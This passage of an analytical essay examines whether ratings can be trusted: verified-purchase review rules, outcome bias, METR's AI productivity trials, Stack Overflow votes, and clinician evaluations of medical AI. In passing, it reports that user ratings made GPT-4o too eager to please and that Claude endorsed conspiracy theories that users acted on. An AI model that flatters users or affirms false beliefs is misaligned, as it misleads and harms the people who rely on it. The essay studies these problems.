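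If reviews from free keys had inflated most of Slitherine's scores, we would expect removing them to lower those scores. The mixed result suggests that the publisher lost mainly honest reviews. The rule may still have been worthwhile for Steam as a whole, because it also removed the reason to hand out keys for praise in future. Comparing scores before and after the change cannot measure that benefit. Kotaku Australia argued that Valve could instead have hired a small team to investigate suspicious games, since 160 was a small share of the thousands on Steam. This would have spared honest developers, but only if the investigators could identify the fakes, which Valve said was getting difficult.

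Dave Gilbert, another developer, complained that the rule excluded the fans most likely to praise his games. If the score should tell a stranger whether to buy the game, that is also a reason to exclude them. A backer who has waited two years for a game can judge it well and still be a poor guide to what other people will think.

Eight days after the announcement, Valve partly reversed the change. Users and developers had complained that thoughtful reviews by outside buyers were now hard to find, because store pages hid them by default. Valve made them visible again but kept them out of the score. This compromise makes sense because readers can judge a written argument for themselves but cannot see which reviews have inflated an average.

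The following year, Valve also stopped counting reviews by players who had received their copy free, according to PC Gamer's *Steam review scores will no longer include unpaid games of any kind*. Under Valve's *User Reviews* rules, anyone who has played a game through Steam may review it, but only reviews from accounts that bought it there affect the score. Rotten Tomatoes, a film review site, similarly introduced an audience score based on ratings from confirmed ticket buyers after trolls flooded some films with negative ratings, according to The Next Web's *Rotten Tomatoes’ new Audience Score makes you prove you’ve seen the movie* (2019).

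### Labels and invitations

In September 2009, Amazon began to mark reviews on its American site as "Verified Purchase" if the reviewer had bought the product there, but it did not exclude other reviews. Its British site did not get the label until March 2012. *The Relationship Between Disclosing Purchase Information and Reputation Systems in Electronic Markets* (Kokkodis and Lappas, 2016) used this delay to compare reviews of the same 2,035 books and 266 electronic products on both sites, before and after the American change.

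The label raised average ratings by 0.5% for books and 0.6% for electronics, which is only about 0.02 stars on averages a little above 4. Kokkodis and Lappas estimate that this was enough to move a product up about 20 places in a ranking, but a jump that large mostly reflects how close together the products were. They also had no room to report the tests that would show whether something else had caused the change. A label is a weak test of restriction because people without a purchase could still post, and their ratings remained in the data.

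Researchers disagree about whether readers value the label. Kokkodis and Lappas found that verified reviews received a larger share of "helpful" votes than similar unverified ones. But in *What Happens When Platforms Disclose the Purchase History Associated with Product Reviews?* (2026), Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that verified reviews received fewer helpfulness votes after Amazon introduced the label. They attribute this to readers' concern about acquisition bias, the tendency of people who chose to buy a product to like it from the start. Unverified reviews also became longer after the change, perhaps because their writers had to work harder to seem credible. Helpful votes are themselves open ratings, and a reader who has not used the product can't easily judge which review is right.

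A site can also recover some of the lost reviews by emailing verified buyers to ask for them, and the replies often come from people who would not otherwise have written one. *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (2016) compares reviews from buyers emailed by the retailer with reviews posted on the website unprompted. The emailed buyers gave consistently higher ratings, and their ratings did not drift over time. The study recommends emailing verified buyers and, by default, showing an average of only their ratings. The higher ratings suggest that unprompted reviewers were unusually critical, so a verified average can rise even if nobody has been faking complaints.

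### Customers who never used the product

The effect of a purchase rule depends on what it checks. *Verified identity* means the site has confirmed who the reviewer is, and *verified use* means it has confirmed that the reviewer has tried the product. *Verified judgement* would mean it has confirmed that the reviewer can tell whether the product is good.

A shop that knows its customers well can still receive reviews from people who never had the product. In *Reviews Without a Purchase*, Anderson and Simester (2014) studied a large retailer that sold its own brand of clothes. About 5% of the reviews on its website came from registered customers with no record of buying the item. According to Kellogg Insight's *Good Customers, Bad Reviews* (2013), the retailer was the only seller of its products and could link purchases to customers through their credit cards. The researchers also ruled out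 gifts as an explanation.

These reviewers were twice as likely as verified buyers to give the lowest rating. They wrote longer reviews but said less about how the clothes fitted or felt. They were unlikely to be working for a competitor, because on average they had bought more than 150 items from the retailer. Over 12,000 customers wrote roughly 15,000 such reviews, little more than one each, so the retailer could not have solved the problem by banning a few repeat offenders. Anderson estimates that the reviews cost the company 1–2% of its revenue.

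His explanation is that loyal customers felt entitled to guide the company. Their reviews contained many phrases such as "carry more" and "go back to", which sound like requests to the retailer. Such a customer may have useful opinions about the retailer's whole range, but other shoppers learn nothing about a sweater from her one-star rating if she never wore it.

Requiring proof of purchase would have removed all these reviews and kept the other 95%. It would have harmed this retailer much less than it harmed some developers on Steam, because the retailer could see every sale of its products, while Valve could verify only purchases made in its own shop.

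But buying a product doesn't prove that the reviewer has used it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in November 2024 that Sitejabber, a review platform, had collected ratings at the checkout, before customers received their purchases. Sitejabber asked them to "rate your overall shopping experience so far", then used the answers to raise its clients' average ratings and review counts. These checkout ratings made up more than 98% of one business's reviews, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform with Misrepresenting Product Reviews*. Without them, the business would have had 1,443 reviews averaging 2.19 stars.

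Sellers can also pay for the purchase. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) describes Facebook groups where agents offer full refunds on Amazon products in exchange for five-star reviews. The researchers posed as American buyers and obtained the agents' training material, which explained how to stop Amazon from deleting the reviews. *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection* (2021) lists other ways around the label, which journalists have reported. Some companies send free products to customers who promise praise, or post parcels to random addresses registered with Amazon accounts. Some sellers take over the reviews of a different product.

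Requiring proof of purchase probably deters fake complaints about competitors more than fake praise for one's own business. A hotelier who wants to post a fake complaint about a neighbour on Expedia has to pay the neighbour for a room, but he can book a room at his own hotel to praise it and get most of the money back. Most of the tricks on Amazon also produce positive reviews. Restricting reviews to buyers could therefore leave average ratings too high, even as it removes fakes.

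### What the law requires

Regulators in the United States, the EU and the UK mostly police what sites claim about their reviews, and none requires sites to accept reviews only from buyers. Mayzlin and colleagues recount that in 2012 the UK's advertising regulator told TripAdvisor to stop claiming that its reviews were honest and came from "real travelers". TripAdvisor could still publish unverified reviews.

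An FTC rule has banned buying and selling fake reviews in the United States since October 2024. According to Customer Experience Dive, the rule covers reviews from people who do not exist and from people who have not experienced the product. The FTC's final order against Sitejabber imposed no fine, but the company now faces penalties of up to $51,744 per violation.

Since May 2022, EU law has required traders who publish consumer reviews to say whether and how they check that reviewers bought or used the product. Traders may not claim that reviews come from such customers unless they take reasonable and proportionate steps to verify it. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews since April 2025 and requires sites to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove them. A site can meet all these requirements without knowing whether its reviewers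 can judge the product.

### Using a product and judging it

Steam checks use more thoroughly than the other sites, since it records how long each reviewer has played and shows this beside the review. But a site can't use playing time alone to decide whether to believe a newcomer or an expert, since both have played the game. Slitherine's Marco Minoli says that people who buy complex war games in cheap bundles sometimes fail to appreciate them and leave negative reviews. He has an interest in discounting bad reviews, though, and a newcomer's complaint may be exactly what other newcomers need to hear.

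A record of use also doesn't show what a review is about. Valve allows players to mark a game down for its developer's business practices, and owners sometimes do so in large numbers as a protest. Valve leaves reviews from those periods out of the game's score if the protest is unrelated to the game. If a player leaves a negative review and then keeps playing for a long time, Steam may ask whether they want to update it. The continued play casts doubt on the original review, even though a verified user wrote it.

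Proof of use doesn't help with credence qualities either. Expedia can confirm that a guest stayed the night, but if there was no fire, the guest can't say whether the fire alarm works.

Companies that collect ratings inside their own chatbots already have something close to proof of purchase. The thumbs-up button appears under an answer, so the company knows the rater at least received it. The ratings that helped make GPT-4o too eager to please came from real ChatGPT users, so Expedia's rule would not have excluded them.

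An AI company usually doesn't know whether a user has tried the AI's advice before rating it. Someone who clicks thumbs-up as soon as a recipe appears is like Sitejabber's customers, who rated their purchases before the parcel arrived. A closer equivalent to Steam's rule would be to count a rating of computer code only if the user had run it. That would exclude people who merely liked the look of the code, but a user who has seen a program work may still not know whether it is secure.

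## Do people who acted on the advice know whether it was right?

People who act on advice usually find out what happened next, but they often still can't tell whether the advice was right. They can't see what other advice would have led to, luck affects the result, and some defects take years to appear. Their ratings are most trustworthy when a mistake has a quick, obvious effect that they can trace to the advice.

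### Regret in conversations with Claude

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has data on users who mentioned acting on Claude's advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for users who came to believe something false, let Claude make a moral judgement for them, or acted against their own values.

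Language models searched the conversations, which protected users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the risk of each harm on a four-step scale from none to severe. If the risk was at least moderate, it also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. For false beliefs, these were remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", or actions based on the belief. For actions, they were often expressions of regret, such as "I regretted it instantly" from someone who had sent a message Claude had drafted.

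The researchers then compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the share in the whole sample. Conversations with signs of an adopted false belief scored above this baseline. Those with signs of a regretted action scored well below it, as did those in which the user had adopted a moral judgement that conflicted with their own values. For all three harms, conversations with a moderate or severe risk scored above the baseline, whether or not they showed signs of actual harm. For example, users seem to like being given a script for a difficult message until they regret using it.

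This contrast is partly built into the method. The model often identified harmful actions from users' complaints, such as telling Claude that its message ruined a date, and someone who has just made such a complaint will probably click thumbs-down. The model had no comparable way to find people who followed equally bad advice and never regretted it. The low ratings therefore show that users mark advice down once they recognise a mistake, but not how often users who act on advice come to recognise one.

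The false beliefs are more informative. Sharma and colleagues used the same method on a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, in which they could also summarise what users had done. Some had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. The consequences included financial losses and legal trouble, yet most of these users still expressed belief rather than regret. A man who confronts his neighbour over an imaginary plot may take the neighbour's anger as proof of the plot, and so still rate the advice highly after acting on it and seeing the result.

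A remark in a transcript is also much weaker evidence than a verified outcome. Claude Opus could not investigate whether a user's colleagues were conspiring against her, so it had to judge how plausible the story was. It could not confirm that anyone had sent a message, or that the message had caused the break-up. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of the model's severity grades were within one step of people's grades, but that is a lenient test on a scale with only four steps.

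The signs were also rare. Those for false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of the December conversations (about 720), and those for actions in 0.018% (about 270). The researchers consider these rates lower bounds, partly because users who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

### Bad luck and bad advice

People can sincerely regret following advice that was good. A chatbot may write a well-judged apology that fails because the recipient has just lost her job. The sender will probably blame the apology, and may blame the chatbot.

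Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested how far people judge a decision by its result. In five studies, they gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions or monetary gambles and their outcomes. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker.

In one case from the first study, which had 20 participants, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that stopped him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and lengthen his life, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician went ahead with the operation. Students rated such decisions higher when the patient survived than when he died, although the risk was the same. In the gambles, they also rated a choice higher when the rejected option turned out badly. Students who were asked said that outcomes should not affect their judgement, but outcomes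 affected it anyway.

The first study had only 20 participants, and the same students judged both successes and failures. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, registered their plan in advance and repeated the study with 692 people recruited online. Each person saw only one kind of outcome, so nobody could compare the two versions, and the bias appeared again.

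Chatbot users, by contrast, rarely know the odds. If someone doesn't know how good an adviser is, a bad result is some evidence against the adviser. Suppose good advice works for 92% of people and poor advice for 80%, and a user initially thinks the advice is equally likely to be good or poor. After a success, the probability that the advice was good rises only from 50% to 53%. After a failure, it falls to 29%. A thumbs-up given because things went well is therefore very weak evidence that the advice was good. A thumbs-down for failure carries more information, though it will still sometimes punish good advice.

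A company can reduce the effect of luck by collecting many reports on the same advice. Good advice would work for about 920 of 1,000 users and poor advice for about 800, a difference that chance would hardly ever produce. The comparison is valid only if the users who received good advice and those who received poor advice had similar problems and were equally likely to report back.

### What would have happened otherwise

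Even pooled reports can't show whether the people who did well would have done so without the advice. Professionals have the same problem. The clinicians who were pleased with AI Consult, a tool that checks their decisions, could not see how the same patients would have fared without it.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, supplied this missing comparison for programmers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI tools for each task, and they recorded how long the work took. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging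 two hours each.

The researchers measured the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

A negative value means that AI saved time. They adjusted their estimate for how difficult the developers had expected each task to be.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
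| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured in the trial | +19% |

Afterwards, the developers believed that a task taking 100 minutes without AI would have taken 80 minutes with it, but the trial's estimate was 119 minutes. Their view had barely changed since before they started, despite many hours of using the tools.

The developers recorded the measured times themselves, so their overall impression conflicted with their own task-by-task reports. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. They could tell which tasks would be long but not how AI affected the time they took, probably because nobody did the same task both with and without AI.

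Some developers said AI made the work easier, and they may have mistaken ease for speed, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence either way. A developer might also reasonably prefer two hours of easier work to an hour and a half of harder work. That developer could honestly give the tool a thumbs-up even though it slowed the work, so the rating would be a poor measure of speed.

The slowdown applies to a narrow setting. The developers knew their projects very well, the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and reviewers held contributions to a high standard. The developers used AI tools from early 2025 and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. With only 16 participants, the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The gap between the developers' impressions and the measured times is more relevant to user ratings than the slowdown, because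 people could misjudge a better tool in the same way.

### When people refuse to work without AI

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect in either group.

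These figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do about half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those asked said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. When developers hold back such tasks, the trial misses the cases in which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part. It believes AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much more.

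The comparison therefore gets harder to make as people come to depend on a tool. A company could pay more, run shorter trials or assign fixed tasks, but it can't make the comparison just by asking users what they think would have happened.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent said that AI had tripled their speed. Median estimates of the increase in value were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. Both answers can be right, because AI can quickly produce things that hardly matter, such as an interactive dashboard that a researcher would otherwise not have built.

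Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 as it would have been otherwise. METR's first trial, which was under way at the time, found that AI slowed people down, but it involved different people doing different work, so both results could be right. A stronger reason for doubt is that seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two of the questions about value, and METR is confident that the two whose public work it could inspect both exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

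METR suggests that AI companies survey managers or productivity researchers instead, because they may give less biased answers. A manager can compare teams, but still needs some way to measure what each team achieved.

### More code and few more releases

The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. In METR's first trial, developers with access to AI wrote 47% more lines of code for tasks of the same expected length. Counting lines would have suggested that AI made them more productive, even though the tasks took longer. For this reason, Becker and colleagues defined the tasks before randomly assigning whether AI could be used.

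In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied several measures at once for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because apparent non-users in the same period might have been using AI privately. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, to agents that work on a task alone.

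The table gives the estimated output of developers who had adopted all the tools, relative to output without them.

| Measure | Output with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

According to MIT Sloan, developers report doing "in a matter of minutes what used to take an entire day." They may be right about writing code, but someone still has to review it, combine it with other people's code and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues think these steps limit the final output.

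They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more code is a poor substitute for people's time. Suppose a release needs code *C* and human effort *H*, with equal weight on each. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

Output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *C* rises to 2.8 times its old level and *H* stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by at most 26%.

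The researchers also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to discover good ones, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

A developer could therefore honestly rate an AI tool a great success after an hour and report six months later that nobody uses the resulting software. If an AI company trains only on the early rating, it may reward code that nobody needs. Counting releases also misses differences in quality, since a much better release still counts as one. The study relies on observational data, excludes software that companies build for internal use, and measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

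### Code that runs

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has long collected both outcome feedback and open ratings. The asker can mark one answer as accepted, and other users can vote answers up or down. The asker has the problem and can run the code, while a voter may only have read the answer. The site used to pin the accepted answer to the top, above answers with more votes.

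In September 2021, the site stopped doing this and began to sort answers by votes. Users had been requesting the change since 2013, and the company said its research on outdated answers supported it. An accepted answer can solve the asker's problem and later become bad advice. For example, a solution written for version 3 of Express, a tool for building web applications, could stay at the top after version 4 made it obsolete. The asker had no reason to come back and accept a different answer, but new visitors could vote for a better one.

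Users disagreed about whose judgement to trust. One argued that the asker was the one with a reason to try the solution, whereas other users often upvoted answers that merely looked convincing. Another replied that askers could accept an answer for any reason or none, and that most of them were new to the site. A popular compromise was to use the accepted mark only to break ties in score. This makes sense if acceptance is useful as one person's report but a weak guide for everyone else.

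The company let each sister site choose whether to keep the pin. By one list from the discussion, 28 communities wanted to remove it and ten wanted to keep it. Puzzling kept it, which makes sense because a person who sets a puzzle usually knows the solution. On Skeptics, where users examine doubtful claims, a moderator said that accepting an answer made little sense and that pinning it was harmful. A person who asks whether a claim is true has no special access to the answer. But the choices don't always follow this pattern. Super User, a site for computer problems, kept the pin, while Ask Ubuntu, which deals with similar problems on one operating system, dropped it. One user complained that sites with tens of thousands of members were deciding on perhaps 30 votes.

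Running code doesn't establish whether it is secure. The code in one answer on the site set aside a fixed amount of memory for a message. It would have worked for anyone who tested it with a short message, but a longer one could overflow that memory and create a security hole. Another user pointed this out within five minutes, evidently from reading the code. The person who had posted the answer took more than two months to fix it.

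Votes don't reliably expose such flaws either. When security researchers classified 785 answers as secure and 644 as insecure, the insecure answers had the higher average score, 14 against 5. People had viewed the insecure answers about twice as often, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Developers have copied insecure code from the site into 196,403 Android apps, and some of them presumably ran the code first and were satisfied.

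Stack Overflow's change is therefore weak evidence that open ratings beat outcome feedback. It shows that one person's success at one time is a poor reason to recommend an answer permanently. A site could instead ask each later user whether the code still worked and show the date of the latest success. That would catch obsolete answers, but finding a security hole would usually take someone who knew what to look for.

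### Patients who rate their doctors

Patients have also experienced the advice and treatment they rate, often over several visits. *Online physician ratings fail to predict actual performance on measures of quality, value, and peer review* (Daskivich et al., 2018) compared online ratings of 78 specialists on five websites with measures of their work. These included how often patients had to return to hospital within 30 days, how long they stayed, what their care cost, and whether the doctor followed guidelines against unnecessary procedures. They also included assessments by other physicians and hospital administrators.

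The researchers found no significant association between patients' ratings and any of these assessments. Of the doctors in the bottom quarter for measured performance, between 5% and 32% were in the bottom quarter of patients' ratings, depending on the website. If ratings were unrelated to performance, the figure would be about 25%. Avoiding the lowest-rated doctors would therefore have done little to protect a patient from the worst performers.

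A doctor's rating on one website predicted the rating on another in five of ten comparisons, so the ratings were not just noise. Patients may have been responding consistently to things they could judge, such as whether the doctor listened or kept them waiting. With only 78 doctors, the study could easily have missed a modest link with performance. Its measures also leave out much of what patients care about, and a short hospital stay is not always a sign of good care. But patients can hardly tell from their own recovery whether a doctor has an unusually high readmission rate, because judging this requires records from many patients, adjusted for how ill they were.

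## Do experts check an answer or only say which one they prefer?

Experts who rate AI answers mostly say which one they prefer. Their knowledge helps them notice mistakes, but they often decide within a minute or two and disagree with one another. The answer keys they write also contain errors. Verifying an answer requires more time, a precise question, evidence that someone else can inspect, and a second reviewer, so it costs far more than collecting a preference.

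### A chatbot arena for clinicians

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe *MedArena*, a website where clinicians compare AI models on their own medical questions. It works like Chatbot Arena but admits only clinicians. American clinicians can sign in through Doximity, a professional network that has already linked their account to a medical licence, or enter their National Provider Identifier, which the site verifies automatically. Clinicians elsewhere must also submit credentials, but nobody verifies them.

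A clinician types a question and sees answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed models. They can continue the conversation before they pick the answer they prefer, call it a tie or reject both. They can also give a written reason.

Between early March and November 1, 2025, 357 clinicians submitted 1,571 preferences, far fewer than the public arena collects. More than 1,200 had arrived by April 23, according to Stanford HAI's *MedArena* (2025), so fewer than 400 came in the next six months. Of the clinicians, 62% had held a licence for at least five years.

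Clinicians gave a reason for only 153 preferences, about one in ten. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, about a fifth accuracy, and about a tenth references and guidelines. A clinician who thinks both answers are correct has to choose on other grounds, so the share for accuracy doesn't show that clinicians care little about it. The clinicians who gave reasons may also differ from the rest.

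Some of the reasons clinicians gave for their votes describe real checks. One clinician, judging two descriptions of a microscope image, rejected the one that invented a balloon-shaped structure inside a cell. Another noticed that a model had cited a reference that does not exist. But the ranking gives these votes the same weight as a vote from a clinician who liked the formatting.

Most clinicians probably didn't read both answers in full. They took a median of 55 seconds to compare a pair, and only about one comparison in ten took longer than five and a half minutes. The median preferred answer had 4,386 characters and the median rejected one 3,804. Together that is roughly 1,300 words, which would take about five minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Some clinicians may have started reading while the answers were still appearing, and an expert can skim for the line that matters, but 55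 seconds leaves little time to look anything up.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether five style features explained the ranking, using the same kind of analysis that Miroyan and colleagues ran on Search Arena's votes. Bold text had a coefficient of 0.63, so an answer one standard deviation ahead in bold text had about a 65% chance of beating an otherwise equal rival. Lists lowered an answer's chance of winning, while length, headers and citations had no significant effect.

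The models' scores with and without these controls correlated at 0.96, although Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first place to third. Formatting and length therefore don't explain most of the ranking. But the controls cover only features a program can count, so they don't account for a confident tone or for whether a figure is real or invented. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may favour persuasive but wrong answers.

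### Two verdicts on OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence is an AI tool that answers doctors' clinical questions and cites medical literature. In June 2026, researchers at NYU Langone Health published *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* in Nature Medicine. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, and Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, describe the study's methods and results in news reports. Soon afterwards, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result.

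| | NYU study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 that doctors had put to NYU's own GPT system | 620 that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, with light rewording |
| Graders | 12 physicians, three per answer | 149 physicians, each grading questions in their own specialty |
| Scale | Each answer alone, from 1 to 4, for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity | Two answers side by side, on a five-point preference scale, for accuracy, clinical usefulness, source quality, ease of verification and completeness |
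| Blinding | Graders did not know which system wrote an answer | The same, with identical formatting for all answers |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Money and interests | OpenEvidence alleges an undisclosed conflict of interest; the researchers say they disclosed all relevant interests | OpenEvidence helped to plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the graders; no author has a link to the company |
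| Result | General models scored 3.52 to 3.62, OpenEvidence 3.24 | For accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 25 points; no general model won more often than it lost |

Each set of questions came from doctors who had chosen one kind of tool, so each set may suit the kind its doctors chose. Feng and colleagues also excluded requests for documentation, translation and summaries, which general models may handle well.

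However, both groups also used questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations with grading criteria, and still disagreed. In the NYU study, GPT-5.2 scored 88 out of 100 on HealthBench and OpenEvidence scored 63. When Feng and colleagues' physicians compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence still came first for accuracy, with a smaller lead of 14 points. The two groups used different samples, but the source of the questions probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

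In the NYU study, AI models graded the HealthBench answers against fixed criteria, whereas Feng and colleagues' physicians compared answers directly. This difference in method may matter more than who did the grading. When Feng and colleagues asked three AI models to repeat the physicians' comparisons, the models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, though they disagreed about the order of the others, and GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers.

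The use of newer general models can't explain the conflict either, because Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared in both studies. It beat OpenEvidence in one and lost in the other, though the first study used a preview version. OpenEvidence may have improved, but it has no public version number, so outsiders can't easily tell.

Presentation is another possible explanation. The NYU graders often found OpenEvidence's answers unclear, and clarity was one of their four criteria. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that overall ratings favour general models because they are more fluent. Feng and colleagues' criteria included source quality and ease of verification, which should favour a tool built around medical literature, but OpenEvidence also won on accuracy alone in their study.

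Even the accuracy ratings may partly reflect length. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. When its answer was shorter, it lost on accuracy more often than it won, by 23 percentage points, but when its answer was longer, it won about as often as it lost. A longer answer can be more complete, but extra length doesn't make a claim more accurate. Length helps explain why GPT-5.5 came last, but not why OpenEvidence came first, since OpenEvidence won more often than it lost with both shorter and longer answers.

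In the main analysis, physicians rated source quality without seeing the citations, so they could judge only from the sources named in the text. OpenEvidence had its largest lead on this measure, 39 points. A separate group of physicians saw the citations and gave OpenEvidence a 36-point lead for accuracy, compared with 25 points without citations. The citations may have helped physicians confirm the claims, or they may have only made the answers look well researched, as irrelevant citations seemed to do for Search Arena's voters. They may also have revealed which answer came from OpenEvidence.

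OpenEvidence's involvement is a reason for caution, but it probably doesn't explain the whole result. Feng ran the analysis without knowing which system was which, and the team published the questions, answers and ratings. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers for accuracy, by 23 points, compared with 34 among account holders. The low response rate is a larger concern, because only 149 of the 12,000 physicians who received the invitation completed the survey, and those interested in the product may have been more likely to reply.

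Both results could be right about what physicians prefer, but neither study shows which system gives more correct answers, because neither compared the physicians' judgments with an independent reference. UpToDate, whose AI tool also did badly in the NYU study, complained that the study lacked "a rigorous clinical reference standard". The same objection applies to the study by Feng and colleagues, in which physicians spent a median of 127 seconds reading two answers and rating them on five qualities.

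### How often experts agree

If experts were checking the same facts, we would expect them to reach the same verdict most of the time. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce.

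When two physicians in Feng and colleagues' study rated the same pair of answers, their ratings were within one step of each other on the five-point scale about three quarters of the time. This is a lenient test, because a rating of "about equal" counts as agreeing with "somewhat better". Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the five qualities but only 0.09 for ease of verification, so physicians hardly agreed on which answers were easier to check.

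Narrower questions don't guarantee agreement. In HealthBench, physicians decide whether an answer meets a specific criterion, such as whether it seeks missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians, who usually worked in pairs. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Physicians said "met" 77% of the time, so two people answering at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases. On these figures, kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is only about 0.36.

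Personal strictness explained little of this, since differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Missing information mattered more. Physicians split on 28% of cases when the question left out context or was ambiguous, but on only 13% both when it contained no uncertainty and when the medical evidence itself was uncertain. This is probably because physicians can agree that the evidence is unclear, but each fills the gap differently when a question omits a patient's age or other medicines. Adding the missing details should therefore help, but only modestly, since this factor explained just 3% of the variation in disagreement.

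Some disagreement may come from experts who would give a different verdict if asked again. Nobody has tested this in HealthBench, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline condition with abnormal cells, they repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared scoring guide to rate 360 AI answers about mental health on eight qualities. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a statistic with a maximum of 1, below the 0.40 that researchers usually regard as the minimum acceptable level. The disagreement was systematic, because each psychiatrist had a coherent but different view of good care. Averaging their scores would hide this difference without showing who was right.

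By contrast, *VERA-MH* (2026) reports agreement of 0.77 among clinicians who rated the safety of simulated conversations after practising with its scoring guide. Its developers had narrowed the questions and arranged them so that each answer led to the next question. Agreement can also vary within a single scoring guide. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts reached a kappa of 0.80 on how far an answer soothed the user, but only 0.40 on how far it endorsed them. These results suggest that a scoring guide helps most when it leaves little room for interpretation, but the studies used different conversations and measures, so they don't prove that narrower questions caused the better agreement.

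### Mistakes in expert answer keys

Experts also write the answer keys that companies use to grade models, and some of these keys are wrong. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 difficult questions in mathematics, science, the humanities and other fields. They offered experts prizes of $5,000 or $500 for questions with answers, and other experts reviewed the submissions. But according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

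FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, later checked the biology and chemistry questions using a mixture of AI and human review. It concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers or showed them to be misleading. Phan and colleagues' follow-up found that experts disagreed with 15.4% of answers overall and 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure was 25% if one expert's dissent was enough, so the rule for settling disagreements can account for much of the gap between the audits.

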